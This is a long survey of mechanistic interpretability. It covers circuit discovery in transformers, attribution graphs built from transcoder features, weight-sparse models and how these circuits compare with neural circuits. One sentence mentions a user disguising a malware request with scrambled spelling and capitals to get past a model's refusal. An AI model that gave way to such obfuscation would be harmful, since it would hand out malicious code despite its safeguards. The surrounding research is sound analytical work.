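The number of heads required rises steeply with the number of readers. GPT-2 small's last layer has 36 readers and 132 heads below it. By Xiao and colleagues' bounds, giving every reader a free choice of writer would take at least 132 heads per reader. Real tasks probably need far less freedom.

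The result covers only direct connections between heads. An MLP between two heads can copy the first head's output into a subspace that only the second uses, and can do so only when another signal in the stream triggers it. In Xiao and colleagues' construction, each such connection takes 128 neurons if heads are 64 dimensions wide, so one of GPT-2 small's MLPs would have enough neurons for 24 connections. A circuit diagram that shows only attention heads would leave out this rerouting.

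Node gating also means that a circuit diagram can omit edges that carry signals in the full model. A search may keep the edges $W_1 \to R_1$ and $W_3 \to R_3$ and drop the cross edges because the unwanted input happens to have little effect on the readers. The dropped edges may still matter on inputs where one writer is much more active than it was in the search.

### Architectures with wiring that depends on the token

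Xiao and colleagues propose an architecture, LoomFormer, that can open and close individual connections. Alongside the ordinary residual stream, each token has a matrix $M$ with a fixed number of rows, or slots. A head writes its output $o_i$ to the slots using a key $k_i$, and a later head reads from them using a query $q_j$:

$$M = \sum_i k_i^{\top} o_i, \qquad u_j = q_j M = \sum_i (q_j \cdot k_i)\, o_i.$$

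The model recomputes these keys and queries at each token from the ordinary residual stream, so the strength $q_j \cdot k_i$ can differ for every pair of heads.

Two slots are enough for the case above. With $k_1 = q_1 = (1, 0)$ and $k_3 = q_3 = (0, 1)$, $R_1$ receives only $W_1$'s output and $R_3$ only $W_3$'s. At the next token, changing $q_1$ to $(0, 1)$ connects $R_1$ to $W_3$ instead. If more writers are active than there are slots, some have to share a slot and can interfere again. By default, LoomFormer has twice as many slots as each layer has heads.

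On ten benchmarks without worked examples, a LoomFormer with 2.8 billion parameters matched the average score of Pythia-12B, a standard transformer trained on the same amount of text. A smaller LoomFormer kept 56% of its improvement over a standard transformer when its keys and queries were made the same for every token. So the token-dependent wiring seems to matter, but much of the benefit comes from the second stream itself.

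In the upper half of the large model, 74% of heads were on at a typical token, compared with 23% in a Pythia model of the same size. We would expect this difference if standard transformers switch heads off partly to prevent interference, although the architectures also differ in other ways.

Attention residuals and hyper-connections, the family of designs that includes DeepSeek-V4's parallel streams, offer less control because all the heads in a layer share the weights used to mix earlier outputs. Those weights can still change from token to token.

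These designs can therefore separate $W_1 \to R_1$ from $W_3 \to R_3$ if the two writers are in different layers and the two readers are too. If $R_1$ and $R_3$ are in the same layer, both receive the same mixture, and the model can again only switch whole heads on and off. Another design, MUDDFormer, allows somewhat more freedom by giving each layer separate mixtures for queries, keys and values.

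In all of these models, an edge can be strong at one token and nearly absent at the next, so a circuit averaged over a dataset may combine edges that never operate together.

### Many circuits for one task

Chen, Jin and colleagues searched GPT-2 for different circuits that can each do the same task alone, with every other edge set to zero. They learned a mask over the edges, as in the methods described earlier, then repeated the search with a penalty for reusing edges from circuits they had already found.

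One circuit for the two-name task had 1,158 edges and another had 1,289. Both ranked the correct name above the other every time, but they shared only 96 edges, or 4.1% of all the edges in either. Two random selections of the same sizes would share about half as many, 46. Across eight other tasks, the overlap was between 5% and 11%, and every circuit's accuracy was above 91%.

Removing either circuit from the full model reduced accuracy to about 46%, slightly worse than guessing. This is surprising, because removing the first circuit leaves all but 96 edges of the second in place, and the second can do the task perfectly by itself. Either the shared edges are crucial or the other edges in the model interfere.

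The shared edges seem important. In 20 searches, the circuits had 929 edges on average, and only 11 edges appeared in all 20 circuits, but those 11 edges alone were still more than 90% accurate. Even without the penalty for reuse, only 20 edges appeared in every circuit, so random starting points alone produced most of the variation.

Chen, Jin and colleagues argue that even the core isn't essential. They reduced it to three edges, which form a path from the input through the first MLP and the value input of head 10.7 to the output. This path alone was 86.7% accurate. When they prohibited all three edges, searches on the whole task failed, but they found accurate circuits when they searched separately on sentences with each order of names. So whether the core is essential depends on whether we count these sentences as one task or two.

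The same three edges interact strongly in the full model. Removing any one leaves accuracy at 99.8% or more, but removing any two reduces it to about 31%. A simple backup path would not explain this, because the three edges lie on one path and removing any one of them already breaks that path.

Head 10.7 also normally works against the correct answer. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues found that it becomes helpful when the mover heads are corrupted, so the three-edge circuit may rely on an effect that the head does not have in the intact model.

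Some of the non-uniqueness comes from a lenient test. A circuit passes if it gives the correct name a higher probability than the wrong one, by any margin. Suppose 20 edges each contribute 1 towards the correct name and a total of 10 is enough. Any ten of these edges then form a minimal circuit, so there are 184,756 minimal circuits, and some pairs of them share no edges. Chen, Jin and colleagues prove a more general version of this argument for models that are approximately linear near the inputs in question.

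With another learned-mask method, a stricter test gave more similar circuits. The least similar pair overlapped by 6% when the circuits were trained only to choose the correct name, and by 34% when they were trained to match the model's whole output distribution. Matching the whole distribution may also keep edges that have nothing to do with names, so greater overlap doesn't guarantee a better explanation of the task.

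Mixing different kinds of examples can also hide real differences between mechanisms. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* sorts examples into clusters before searching for circuits, then tests each circuit on the other clusters' examples. In one comparison in Llama 3.1 8B, a circuit for problems with three operands also worked on problems with two, but the two-operand circuit worked only on two-operand problems. Failure on another circuit's examples is better evidence of distinct mechanisms than a difference in edges. Using this kind of test, Makou and colleagues found that their circuits for rare and common tokens were interchangeable, and they got similar results in a smaller experiment on subject–verb agreement.

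### One circuit for many tasks

A circuit can also fail to be specific to its task, as Li and Subramani found for circuits made of whole components. Their six tasks were addition, Boolean logic, the two-name task, a multiple-choice task about colours and two sets of general-knowledge questions. For both scoring methods, the table shows how much more accuracy a task lost when they removed its own circuit than when they removed another task's.

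| Nodes in the circuit | Extra loss from own circuit, EAP-IG | Extra loss from own circuit, RelP |
|---|---|---|
| Attention heads and MLP blocks | 0.7 points | 5.4 points |
| MLP neurons | 29.4 points | 26.8 points |

Much of the contrast comes from treating each MLP block as a single component. In Llama 3.2 3B, all six component-level circuits found with EAP-IG shared 14 MLP blocks and three attention heads, one of which was mainly an attention sink. An MLP block contains thousands of neurons, so two tasks can depend on the same block without using the same computation inside it.

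Discarding the shared components didn't usually leave a circuit specific to one task. When Li and Subramani removed only the components that one task's circuit had and another's lacked, they generally damaged other tasks about as much as the target task, or more. Addition was the exception. It lost 95% of its accuracy, while other tasks lost 25%. Neuron-level circuits were not always specific either, since removing the one for the two-name task left accuracy on that task unchanged.

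These results weaken the common argument that circuits with overlapping components share an algorithm. Merullo and colleagues found some of the same heads in the name circuit and the colour circuit. Those heads could belong to a shared algorithm, or many unrelated tasks could need them. Removing the heads and testing the model on unrelated tasks would help distinguish the two explanations.

The search method also affects specificity. Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues considered only attention heads and measured specificity as the damage to the target task minus the average damage to other tasks. JuntaLearner averaged 0.48 with one setting per model, exact single-head patching 0.47, and the better version of EAP-IG 0.29. In Qwen3-1.7B, removing EAP-IG's top-ranked heads harmed the other tasks more than the target on three of five tasks. Its top heads also overlapped more between tasks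 than those found by exact patching. Component-level circuits can therefore be moderately specific if they leave out MLP blocks and the search measures effects accurately.

### What a circuit can still be used for

A faithful circuit shows that a particular set of edges is enough to reproduce a behaviour on certain inputs when everything else is replaced in a certain way. This remains true if another circuit is also sufficient, but the second circuit contradicts the claim that the model needs the first circuit's edges or that the edges left out of the first circuit do nothing.

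Circuits also remain useful for testing a proposed mechanism. If the account of induction is right, the previous-token head affects the induction head through the induction head's keys, and disrupting this path will impair copying. Impaired copying supports the mechanism even if ACDC would have chosen other edges. A negative result is harder to interpret because the path may be one input to an OR gate, so researchers have to block the likely alternatives and repeat the test before they can reject the mechanism.

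Anyone who wants to disable a behaviour should choose a circuit by how removing it affects that behaviour and other tasks. Matryoshka attribution selects components for their ability to reproduce behaviour. Across 15 combinations of model and task, it scored higher on faithfulness than JuntaLearner's default setting in eight, but removing JuntaLearner's circuits did more damage to the target task in 12 and was more specific to that task in 13.

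Edges from a single search are poor evidence of how two models differ or how one model's mechanisms differ between tasks. Makou and colleagues recommend repeating the search and keeping the edges that appear in most runs, which removes many of the arbitrary choices. Agreement can still reflect a bias in the method, so the remaining edges need testing on new inputs and, ideally, with another search method.

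## Circuits built from features or sparse weights

Many of the problems with transformer circuits arise because their nodes and edges rule out few possibilities. Some researchers have therefore divided the model into much smaller nodes, only a few of which are active on a given text. Others have trained new models in which almost all the weights are zero, so most connections don't exist.

### Features as nodes

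In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) build circuits from the features of a cross-layer transcoder, an interpretable replacement for the model's MLPs. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and helps reproduce the MLP outputs at that layer and all later ones. A training penalty keeps most features inactive. The largest version for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, with about 235 active at a typical token.

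Replacing a model's MLPs with a transcoder changes its predictions. In an 18-layer research model, the version with 10 million transcoder features chose the same next token as the original on only half of the test prompts. To study a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues therefore run the original model on it and use the results to correct the transcoder version. They fix the attention patterns and normalisation divisors at their values from that run, and add back whatever the transcoder failed to reproduce. The corrected version gives exactly the original output, but only on that prompt.

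With those quantities fixed, the direct effect of one feature on another's input is linear. The edge from a source feature $s$ to a target feature $t$ has weight

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t},$$

where $a_s$ is the source's activation and $w_{s \to t}$ is the virtual weight, summed over every route from $s$ to $t$ through the residual stream and the attention heads. The resulting diagram is an attribution graph. If the two writers in the earlier example were features, their edges into $r_1$ would have weights of 2 and 0.6.

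Suppose the transcoder captured only 0.4 of that 0.6. The other 0.2 would come from an error node, which has outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so nobody can trace it further back. In one test, a user tried to disguise a request for malware with scrambled spelling and capitals. Almost every node on the scrambled words was an error node, and the graph didn't show why the model refused.

Errors build up along a path. For one published prompt, Ameisen and colleagues report a completeness score of 0.80, which means that features and tokens supplied about 80% of the input to the important nodes. The replacement score, the share of influence on the output that traces back to the prompt's tokens, was 0.61. A graph made with a separate transcoder for each layer had nearly the same completeness, 0.78, but a replacement score of only 0.37, probably because per-layer graphs tend to have longer paths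 and every extra step adds more error.

*Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) improved both scores with a transcoder that divides its active features among layers as needed. It also gives a reason not to rely on the replacement score alone. The design that was worst at reproducing MLP outputs had the second-best replacement score, because it kept 452 features active per token, compared with 360 for the best-scoring design.

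Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so Ameisen and colleagues prune the graph. They take the absolute value of each edge, scale the edges into each node to add up to 1, and sum over all paths with the same kind of series that gave total influence in the worm. They then keep the nodes with the most influence on the output. For a prompt that asks the model to complete an acronym, the choice of threshold had these effects:

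| Share of influence kept | Nodes left | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

Because the procedure ignores signs, two paths that cancel each other can both survive pruning.

### Adding 36 and 59

Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "calc: 36+59=", which it completes with 95. The graph shows several parallel paths. On one, features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 feed a "lookup" feature that responds to that pair of digits, which feeds features for sums ending in 5. On another, features for the rough size of each number lead to a feature for sums near 92. Features for sums ending in 95 combine the two kinds of information.

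The lookup step is needed because no feature can detect "the sum is 5" directly from features for the separate numbers. A feature adds up its inputs and becomes active if the total is high enough. If it is active for 1 + 4 and for 2 + 3, it must also be active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, because both pairs of sums use the same four numbers.

To test the graph, the researchers reversed groups of features in the original model, setting each to the negative of its normal activation. Reversing the features for "ends in 6" suppressed the lookup feature and the features for sums ending in 5, but left the feature for sums near 92 mostly intact. The model answered 98, keeping the tens digit but ending in 8, as 9 + 9 would. By the same reasoning, reversing "ends in 9" should have produced 92, but the model answered 91. The experiment is better evidence for separate paths for the last digit and the approximate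 size than for any exact account of the wrong answers.

Such experiments are a weaker test than they seem, because with attention held fixed, reversing a feature is almost bound to affect the features it has direct edges to, since the edges were calculated from the same weights. Effects further along, such as the change in the answer, are the informative results. Across 20 prompts, one feature's influence on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of removing the first feature. But when Ameisen and colleagues disturbed the original model and its corrected copy in the same way, the two responses diverged more with each layer.

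### Explaining the attention patterns

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) explains that the direct effects are exact for the corrected copy, but holding attention fixed leaves out any influence a feature has on where the heads attend.

One of Ameisen and colleagues' prompts mentions "Aunt Sally" and ends with a second "Aunt". Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts "Sally", and the graph shows an edge from the earlier "Sally" to that prediction. The graph doesn't show why a head attended to the earlier "Sally", which is the most important part of induction. Elhage and colleagues could already explain that part in their two-layer models.

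Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, fill the gap by splitting the attention score into pairs of features. If the stream at position $i$ is a sum of feature vectors $u_a$ with activations $f_a$, and the stream at position $j$ is a sum of vectors $u_b$ with activations $g_b$, the score before scaling is

$$x_i^\top W_{QK}\, x_j = \sum_{a,b} f_a\, g_b \left(u_a^\top W_{QK}\, u_b\right) + \text{terms for biases and errors}.$$

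A hundred active features at each position give 10,000 pairs, which the researchers sort by size. They also calculate how much each head contributes to each edge. Between distant layers, there are too many routes through successive heads to do this, so they use features of the residual stream at every layer, which means each edge crosses only one layer. The features come from sparse autoencoders, networks that learn to rebuild a vector from a few active features. Unlike transcoders, sparse autoencoders don't replace the MLPs, so edges that pass through an MLP are no longer linear.

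On the "Aunt Sally" prompt, the heads that fetch "Sally" match general features for names and, separately, features for the names of aunts and uncles. Kamath and colleagues removed the aunt-or-uncle feature from the keys of 3% to 10% of the model's heads, and the model began to predict generic aunts' names. When they froze the other heads' attention, they needed to change fewer than half as many heads. This suggests that some heads had been compensating for others, as backup heads do in GPT-2 small.

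The heads that serve as the standard previous-token head were also more specialized than the name suggests. Their scores came mainly from matches between first-name features at one position and features for titles such as "Aunt" or "Mr." at the other. Kamath and colleagues hadn't yet studied the role of position in these scores.

The method explains a score, but an attention weight also depends on the scores of all the other positions, and researchers still have to look for important competing positions by hand. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) instead looks for interpretable subspaces inside a head's queries and keys, and can calculate how much of each score those subspaces leave unexplained. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) changed the model itself, training it further to make its attention sparse. Accounting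 for 90% of an average edge in an attribution graph then took 16.1 times fewer pairs of positions and 3.4 times fewer heads than in ordinary GPT-2.

### Neurons as nodes

A transcoder takes a lot of compute to train and never quite matches the model. Using the model's own neurons avoids this reconstruction error. Researchers had mostly dismissed neurons because many respond to several unrelated things and circuits built from them seemed far too large.

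According to *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, the circuits in earlier comparisons were large partly because they used the coordinates of an MLP's output, which, like those of the residual stream, are not natural units. Using the activations of the neurons inside the MLP made the circuits about 100 times smaller. When neurons were scored with relevance patching, around 200 of them in Llama 3.1 8B were enough for near-perfect faithfulness on subject–verb agreement, about as few nodes as a circuit of sparse-autoencoder features needed.

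The edges were less economical. Among the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons, the circuit needed roughly 100,000 edges to exceed 80% faithfulness.

The same researchers traced how the chat version of the model names the capital of the state containing Dallas. The search returned 257 neurons, from which they picked 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, including "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capitals of other states. Changing any group except "state" altered the model's top answer. One neuron in layer 23 had a similar role in many questions. Adjusting it could switch the answer from the capital to the state in most of 50 such questions.

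### Training most connections away

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small models on Python code with a strict limit on nonzero weights. After every training step, they kept the largest entries of each weight matrix and set the rest to zero. A zeroed weight could return if a later update made it large enough. They started with all the weights and gradually lowered the limit, until the sparsest models had about one nonzero weight in 1,000. They also kept only about a quarter of the activations at each kind of node.

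Sparse weights give the coordinates of the residual stream a meaning they don't have in an ordinary transformer. Rotating the stream would make most of the zero weights nonzero, so the choice of axes is no longer arbitrary. Gao and colleagues can therefore treat each place where a component reads or writes a single coordinate as a node. Each neuron and each dimension inside an attention head is also a node, and each nonzero weight is an edge. A neuron that reads one coordinate and writes to another makes a circuit of three nodes and two edges.

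"Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits" compares circuit sizes on 20 tasks, each a choice between two ways to continue some code. For each task, a learned mask removed as many nodes as possible while keeping the loss at a target value, usually 0.15. The removed nodes were held at their average activation, and circuit size was the number of edges that remained. Circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than in a dense model that predicted code equally well. Deleting only a circuit's nodes from the sparse model severely damaged performance, so the rest of the model contained no equally good backup.

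The smallest circuit they describe closes a string with the right kind of quotation mark. In Python a string that opens with a double quote has to end with one, and likewise for single quotes. The circuit works as follows:

1. In the first MLP, one neuron detects an opening quote of either kind. A second neuron is positive for a double quote and negative for a single one.
2. A head in layer 10 uses the first neuron's signal as its key. At the end of the string its query is always positive, so it attends to the opening quote.
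3. The head's value is the second neuron's signal. The head copies this to the end of the string, where a positive value favours a double quote and a negative value favours a single one.

This circuit has 12 nodes and nine edges. The two neurons and the two dimensions inside the head have 41 edges in total, so someone who started with these parts and knew nothing about the task would have only those connections to check.

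Other tasks were harder. A circuit that decides whether to close one bracket or two has a core of six channels with 283 edges, and the researchers left out components with another 1,217 edges. So even a simple behaviour may be difficult to trace for someone who doesn't know the task in advance.

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power, for both training and use, as dense models that perform equally well. In a model of fixed size, setting more weights to zero made the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Widening the model without adding nonzero weights made the circuits smaller and the predictions better. However, Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping the circuits interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and they think such models are unlikely ever to match the most capable models.

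### What an edge means, and what its absence means

An edge in an attribution graph connects two features, but its weight sums separate contributions. If one head contributes 3 and another contributes −2, the graph shows a single edge of 1. Cross-layer features can also merge steps that the model takes separately. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the per-layer graph contains a chain of seven steps in which Copenhagen features activate one another, while the cross-layer graph reduces the whole chain to features in the first layer. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that merging steps makes the graph easier to read but can misrepresent the model.

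In a weight-sparse model, each edge of a circuit is a single stored weight. A component that reads a coordinate of the residual stream still receives only the sum of what earlier components wrote there, but few nonzero weights write to each coordinate, so few components could have contributed.

We can infer much more from a missing edge in the weight-sparse model. Suppose one neuron writes to five of 2,000 coordinates and a later neuron reads from five. If training had placed these at random, the chance that they shared any coordinate would be about 1%. If they shared none, the virtual weight between the neurons would be exactly zero on every possible text. Like a missing synapse, a zero weight rules out a direct effect (leaving normalisation aside) but not an indirect one.

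An edge can be missing from an attribution graph because the virtual weight is small, because pruning removed the edge, because the influence runs through attention patterns, or because one of the features is inactive. Sometimes a feature's inactivity helps explain the output. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, has "can't answer" features that other features suppress when the question is about a familiar person. When the model makes up an answer, the explanation may be that these features were inactive, but a graph of active features omits them unless the researcher knows to add them.

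### One prompt or the whole model

Ameisen and colleagues describe the attribution graph as only "locally valid". A feature may not recur even where one would expect it to. For example, they wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. They often have to group similar features by hand to describe a mechanism.

Virtual weights between features don't depend on the prompt, but interference weights make them hard to read as a map of the whole model. Weighting each connection by how often its two features are active together removes many irrelevant connections, but it also hides inhibition, because a feature that reliably silences another is never active at the same time as the one it silences. Restricting the map to one subject worked better. Most connections between features active on at least ten of 10,000 addition problems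 made sense.

Neurons are the same units on every prompt, but Li and Subramani found that few of them recur in the circuits for different examples of the same task. They also report preliminary evidence that circuits of transcoder features are no better than neuron circuits at being both consistent within a task and specific to it.

The weights of a sparse model are the same for every text, but each published circuit covers one task. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, asked whether a single MLP weight can have one meaning everywhere. They deleted a weight, collected the places where the predictions changed most, and had a language model write a short rule describing those places. They counted a rule as good if restoring the weight only where the rule applied recovered at least 75% of the lost performance, and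 restoring it everywhere else recovered no more than 25%. In one sparse model, a weight mattered mainly around words such as "called" and "shouted".

On new text, 15% of the nonzero weights sampled from Gao and colleagues' model passed reliably, as did 9.6% in another sparse model, compared with 1.5% and 0.4% in two dense models. Sparsity helps, but most nonzero weights in the sparse models still have no short description that holds across the training text. The test also covers only when a weight matters, so a weight can pass even if no one knows what it contributes.

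### Are the nodes artefacts?

A transcoder could reproduce an MLP's outputs with features that the model doesn't use. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) give the best evidence for this objection in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*. They examined 13 public transcoders and found that many features are nearly copies of single neurons, with closely matching input and output directions. In the late layers of Gemma models, these copies accounted for 58% of feature activity in the smallest model and 83% in the largest.

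The remaining features were less stable. In a transcoder with about 32,000 features, 9,800 had a close match in a second training run, and 7,600 of those were copies of neurons. In a transcoder with a million features, only 22,000 had a match, and just under half of those were copies. Some non-neuron features therefore recurred, but the great majority in the million-feature transcoder did not. The non-neuron features also predicted poorly how the MLP's output responds to small changes in its input.

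Shabalin and Piotrowski then kept only the most active neurons and trained a simple linear correction for their output. This kept the model's predictions closer to the original than transcoders did, even though it reproduced the MLP outputs less accurately. Transcoders therefore seem to learn some detail that the predictions don't depend on.

Transcoders do capture some things that single neurons miss. For 1,500 two-word phrases, the best-matching transcoder feature responded most strongly to the right phrase 76% of the time, while neurons almost never did. Neurons are about as interpretable as features only when they are strongly active. In early layers, far fewer features are copies of neurons, so a graph built from neurons could look quite different there.

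Interventions are evidence for attribution graphs because they change the original model and often have the predicted effect. The Dallas circuit adds some support, since the six groups of neurons in Llama match the categories that earlier work had found with transcoder features in Claude 3.5 Haiku. That agreement would be more convincing if the researchers had not known the categories when they chose 23 neurons out of 257. Successful interventions show that a group of features affects the answer as expected, but the number of nodes, the length of the paths and the missing edges could still come from the dictionary rather than the model.

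Circuits in weight-sparse models need no dictionary, so their nodes and edges are parts of the model itself. But the training constraint may have produced mechanisms that ordinary models don't use.

Gao and colleagues' bracket circuit provides one test of whether dense models use an algorithm similar to a sparse model's. In the sparse model, one head averages a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text, and a later head closes two brackets if the average is high enough. A very long list should dilute the average and make the model close too few. The sparse model made this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability. This is good evidence that the algorithms are similar, though dense models could fail on long lists for other reasons, and the result provides little evidence about their wiring.

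They also trained sparse models alongside an existing four-layer dense model, with "bridges" that translate activity between the sparse and dense models at each layer. In one sparse model, they changed the coordinate for the type of quotation mark and carried the change across the bridge to the dense model, which became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quote. A similar experiment, on whether a line of code should end with a colon, had a weaker effect.

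## Whether the two kinds of circuit are the same kind of object

In a weight-sparse transformer, an edge is a stored number, much as an edge in the knee-jerk diagram is a synapse. In an ordinary transformer, an edge is one term in a sum, which researchers separate from the others to test. Whether neural and transformer circuits are the same kind of object depends on what a circuit is, and researchers and philosophers have given or implied three answers to that question.

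### Three answers

The simplest answer is that both are mechanisms, which philosophers of science define as entities and activities organised so that together they produce or maintain some phenomenon. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to language models and points out that biologists, physicists and economists already explain things this way. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) draws a parallel with neuroscience, since brains and artificial networks both look like black boxes and researchers can alter one part of either at a time to learn what it contributes. *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (2024) takes a similar position on deep networks in general, although its clearest example is an image classifier, not a transformer.

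On this view, the reflex arc and the induction circuit are the same kind of thing because both are causal subgraphs that explain a behaviour. That seems true but implies very little, because a kidney and a stock market are also mechanisms in this sense, and nobody expects findings about one to apply to the other.

A second answer is that a neural circuit is a physical structure, while a transformer circuit is a description of a computation. A synapse in a worm exists regardless of which behaviour is being studied. Barez and colleagues imply something like this distinction. They use "mechanism" for the organisation of activity and transformations inside the model that produces a behaviour, and "circuit" for a subgraph that represents the mechanism. They also define the subgraph for a fixed computation. If a test of faithfulness is added, the circuit also depends on the chosen inputs, the measure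 of performance and the replacement values.

But this compares a single synapse with a whole transformer circuit. The worm's "touch circuit" was also selected from a much larger wiring diagram by someone with a behaviour in mind. *Neuronal Circuits* (Parker, 2025) describes neural circuits as assemblies of neurons that influence sensory, motor and cognitive functions, so function is part of the definition there too. And a transformer's weights, like synapses, exist whether or not anyone has picked a task.

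That suggests a third answer, which is to match each notion in one field with its counterpart in the other.

| | Nervous system | Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Possible direct connections | Connectome | Map of virtual weights |
| Measured effects | Signal atlas | Patching results |
| Selection held to explain a behaviour | Synaptic circuit | Transformer circuit |

Wang comes close to this answer by distinguishing the connections a transformer could use from the signals sent over them. Randi and colleagues make the same distinction in their work on the worm.

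The middle row is the least exact match. The worm atlas records how other neurons respond to one neuron, whereas a search for a transformer circuit usually records only how one edge affects the model's final output. Ahmad and colleagues' experiment, which recorded the responses of later units, is probably the closest thing to an atlas. An edge patch also isolates a direct effect, which stimulating a whole neuron can't do.

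### When a part belongs to a mechanism

If both kinds of circuit are mechanisms, we need a way to tell which parts belong to each. The philosopher Carl Craver proposed a test, which he calls mutual manipulability, in *Explaining the Brain* (2007). A part belongs to the mechanism for a behaviour if an experimenter can change the behaviour by changing the part, and can change what the part does by changing the behaviour.

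Silencing the inhibitory interneuron in the knee-jerk circuit stops the hamstring from relaxing, and tapping the knee makes the interneuron fire. Because the effects run in both directions, the interneuron counts as part of the reflex. Stopping the heart also soon abolishes the reflex, but tapping the knee has almost no effect on the heartbeat, so the heart is a background condition rather than part of the reflex.

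The mover heads in GPT-2 small also pass. Corrupting them weakens the model's preference for the correct name, at least if the backup heads can't take over, and changing which name is repeated changes where they attend. But nearly every other component in the model also passes the second half of the test. Changing one name in the prompt changes the vectors at that position and at many later ones, so most components there will produce at least slightly different outputs.

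The most likely equivalents of the heart are the MLP blocks that Li and Subramani found in the circuits for all six of their tasks. Unlike the heart, these blocks respond to any change in the prompt, so Craver's test can't exclude them unless we add a minimum response size or check whether removing them harms unrelated tasks just as much. The residual stream makes the test much easier to pass than it is in the spinal cord.

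Redundancy causes the opposite problem in both fields. If any one of several neurons can drive a muscle, killing one that normally takes part may change nothing. A dormant backup head fails the first half of Craver's test in the intact model but passes it once the mover heads are removed. We could say that the backup head belongs to the mechanism only under some conditions, but then the circuit for the task has no fixed set of components.

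A circuit can pass the test without explaining the behaviour. The neuroscience paper *Causal Circuit Explanations of Behavior* argues that researchers too easily conclude that neurons explain a behaviour because the behaviour depends on them, and that calling a circuit "necessary and sufficient" is misleading at best. The same criticism applies to a faithful transformer circuit with thousands of edges that nobody can interpret.

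### Nodes that don't depend on the task

A neuron's membrane separates it from its neighbours whatever the animal is doing. Attention heads and MLP neurons are about as well defined, because the model's code specifies each head and the nonlinear function acts on each MLP neuron separately. We can list all of these units before choosing a task to study.

Features are a more awkward case. They don't depend on the task under study, because researchers train the dictionary on general text, but they do depend on choices such as the dictionary's size. A larger dictionary may split one feature into several narrower ones. Williams and colleagues think this is a problem only for people who assume that a network has one true decomposition. Biologists don't need that assumption. They treat a neuron's firing as a simple activity in an account of a reflex and as a complicated mechanism in an account of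 ion channels, and neither level is more real. Which decomposition of a model is best will likewise depend on whether we want to control its outputs, understand how it generalises or detect deception.

This is a good reply to the worry about splitting, but not to every worry about features. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that most features in a million-feature transcoder had no close match when the transcoder was trained again, whereas ion channels are still there when someone repeats an experiment. We can accept many levels of description without accepting units that appear in one training run but not the next.

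Neuroscience has doubtful units too. In *Developing Concepts for Neuroscience*, Haueis and Margulies (2026) discuss the cortical column, a vertical strip of cortex whose neurons respond to similar stimuli. Vernon Mountcastle introduced the idea in the 1950s after finding that responses in a cat's cortex changed abruptly about every half millimetre. But stained tissue shows no boundaries at those points. Mountcastle later proposed a much thinner "minicolumn", held together by strong vertical connections, but better methods then showed that about 90% of a minicolumn's synapses connect it with neurons more than a tenth of a millimetre away.

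Brains and transformers both have units defined by how the system is built, such as neurons and attention heads, and units that researchers infer from activity, such as cortical columns and features. In this respect, a circuit of attention heads may have more in common with a reflex arc, which is made of neurons, than a circuit of cortical columns does.

### Edges that can't change one at a time

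The edges differ more, because synapses can change one at a time and virtual weights generally can't. Synapses aren't fully independent, since a neuron that stops making its transmitter weakens all its synapses that use that transmitter. But much of what neuroscientists say about learning assumes that individual synapses can change.

To see what prevents this in a transformer, take the two writers from the earlier example, $w_1 = (1, 0, 0)$ and $w_2 = (0.6, 0.8, 0)$, and add a third, $w_3 = (0, 1, 0)$. Because $w_2 = 0.6\,w_1 + 0.8\,w_3$, every possible reader $r$ must satisfy

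$$r \cdot w_2 = 0.6\,(r \cdot w_1) + 0.8\,(r \cdot w_3).$$

The reader $r_1 = (1, 0, 0)$ has virtual weights of 1, 0.6 and 0 from the three writers. Suppose the network would work better if the 0.6 were 0. If the other two weights stay at 1 and 0, the equation fixes the middle one at 0.6. Changing the reader to $(1, -0.75, 0)$ removes the unwanted weight, but gives the reader a weight of −0.75 from $w_3$ instead of 0. Changing $w_2$ instead would alter that writer's connection to nearly every other reader. A real stream has many more dimensions, but it also has many more writers than dimensions, so the rank limit imposes a huge number of equations like this one.

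An experimenter can still change one edge alone by patching it. Williams and colleagues count support for intervention as a key virtue of mechanistic explanations, and edge patching looks excellent by that standard. But we learn from it what would happen if one connection changed while all the others stayed the same, and neither training nor the model's own activity can usually produce such an isolated change.

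This is probably the best evidence that the two kinds of circuit are different, but it applies to one design, not to artificial networks in general. In Gao and colleagues' weight-sparse models, training can change one edge without changing another. If an edge has to be separately adjustable to count as wiring, those models have wiring and GPT-2 mostly doesn't.

### Missing edges, loops and boundaries

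Most of the difference between a missing synapse and an edge left out of a transformer circuit disappears when each is compared with its closest counterpart. A missing synapse corresponds to a virtual weight near zero, while a pair of neurons that showed no connection in the worm atlas corresponds to an edge that appeared unimportant in patching. The atlas and patching results both depend on a threshold, and both can be wrong about untested conditions.

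Some motor neurons drive slow, sustained movements such as walking, and others drive brief, forceful ones such as jumping. A physiologist who recorded from a neuron that drives jumping while the animal walked might find no related activity and wrongly conclude that the cell had nothing to do with movement. Similarly, someone who searches for a transformer circuit using only sentences in which the repeated name comes second could wrongly conclude that an edge has no role in the task.

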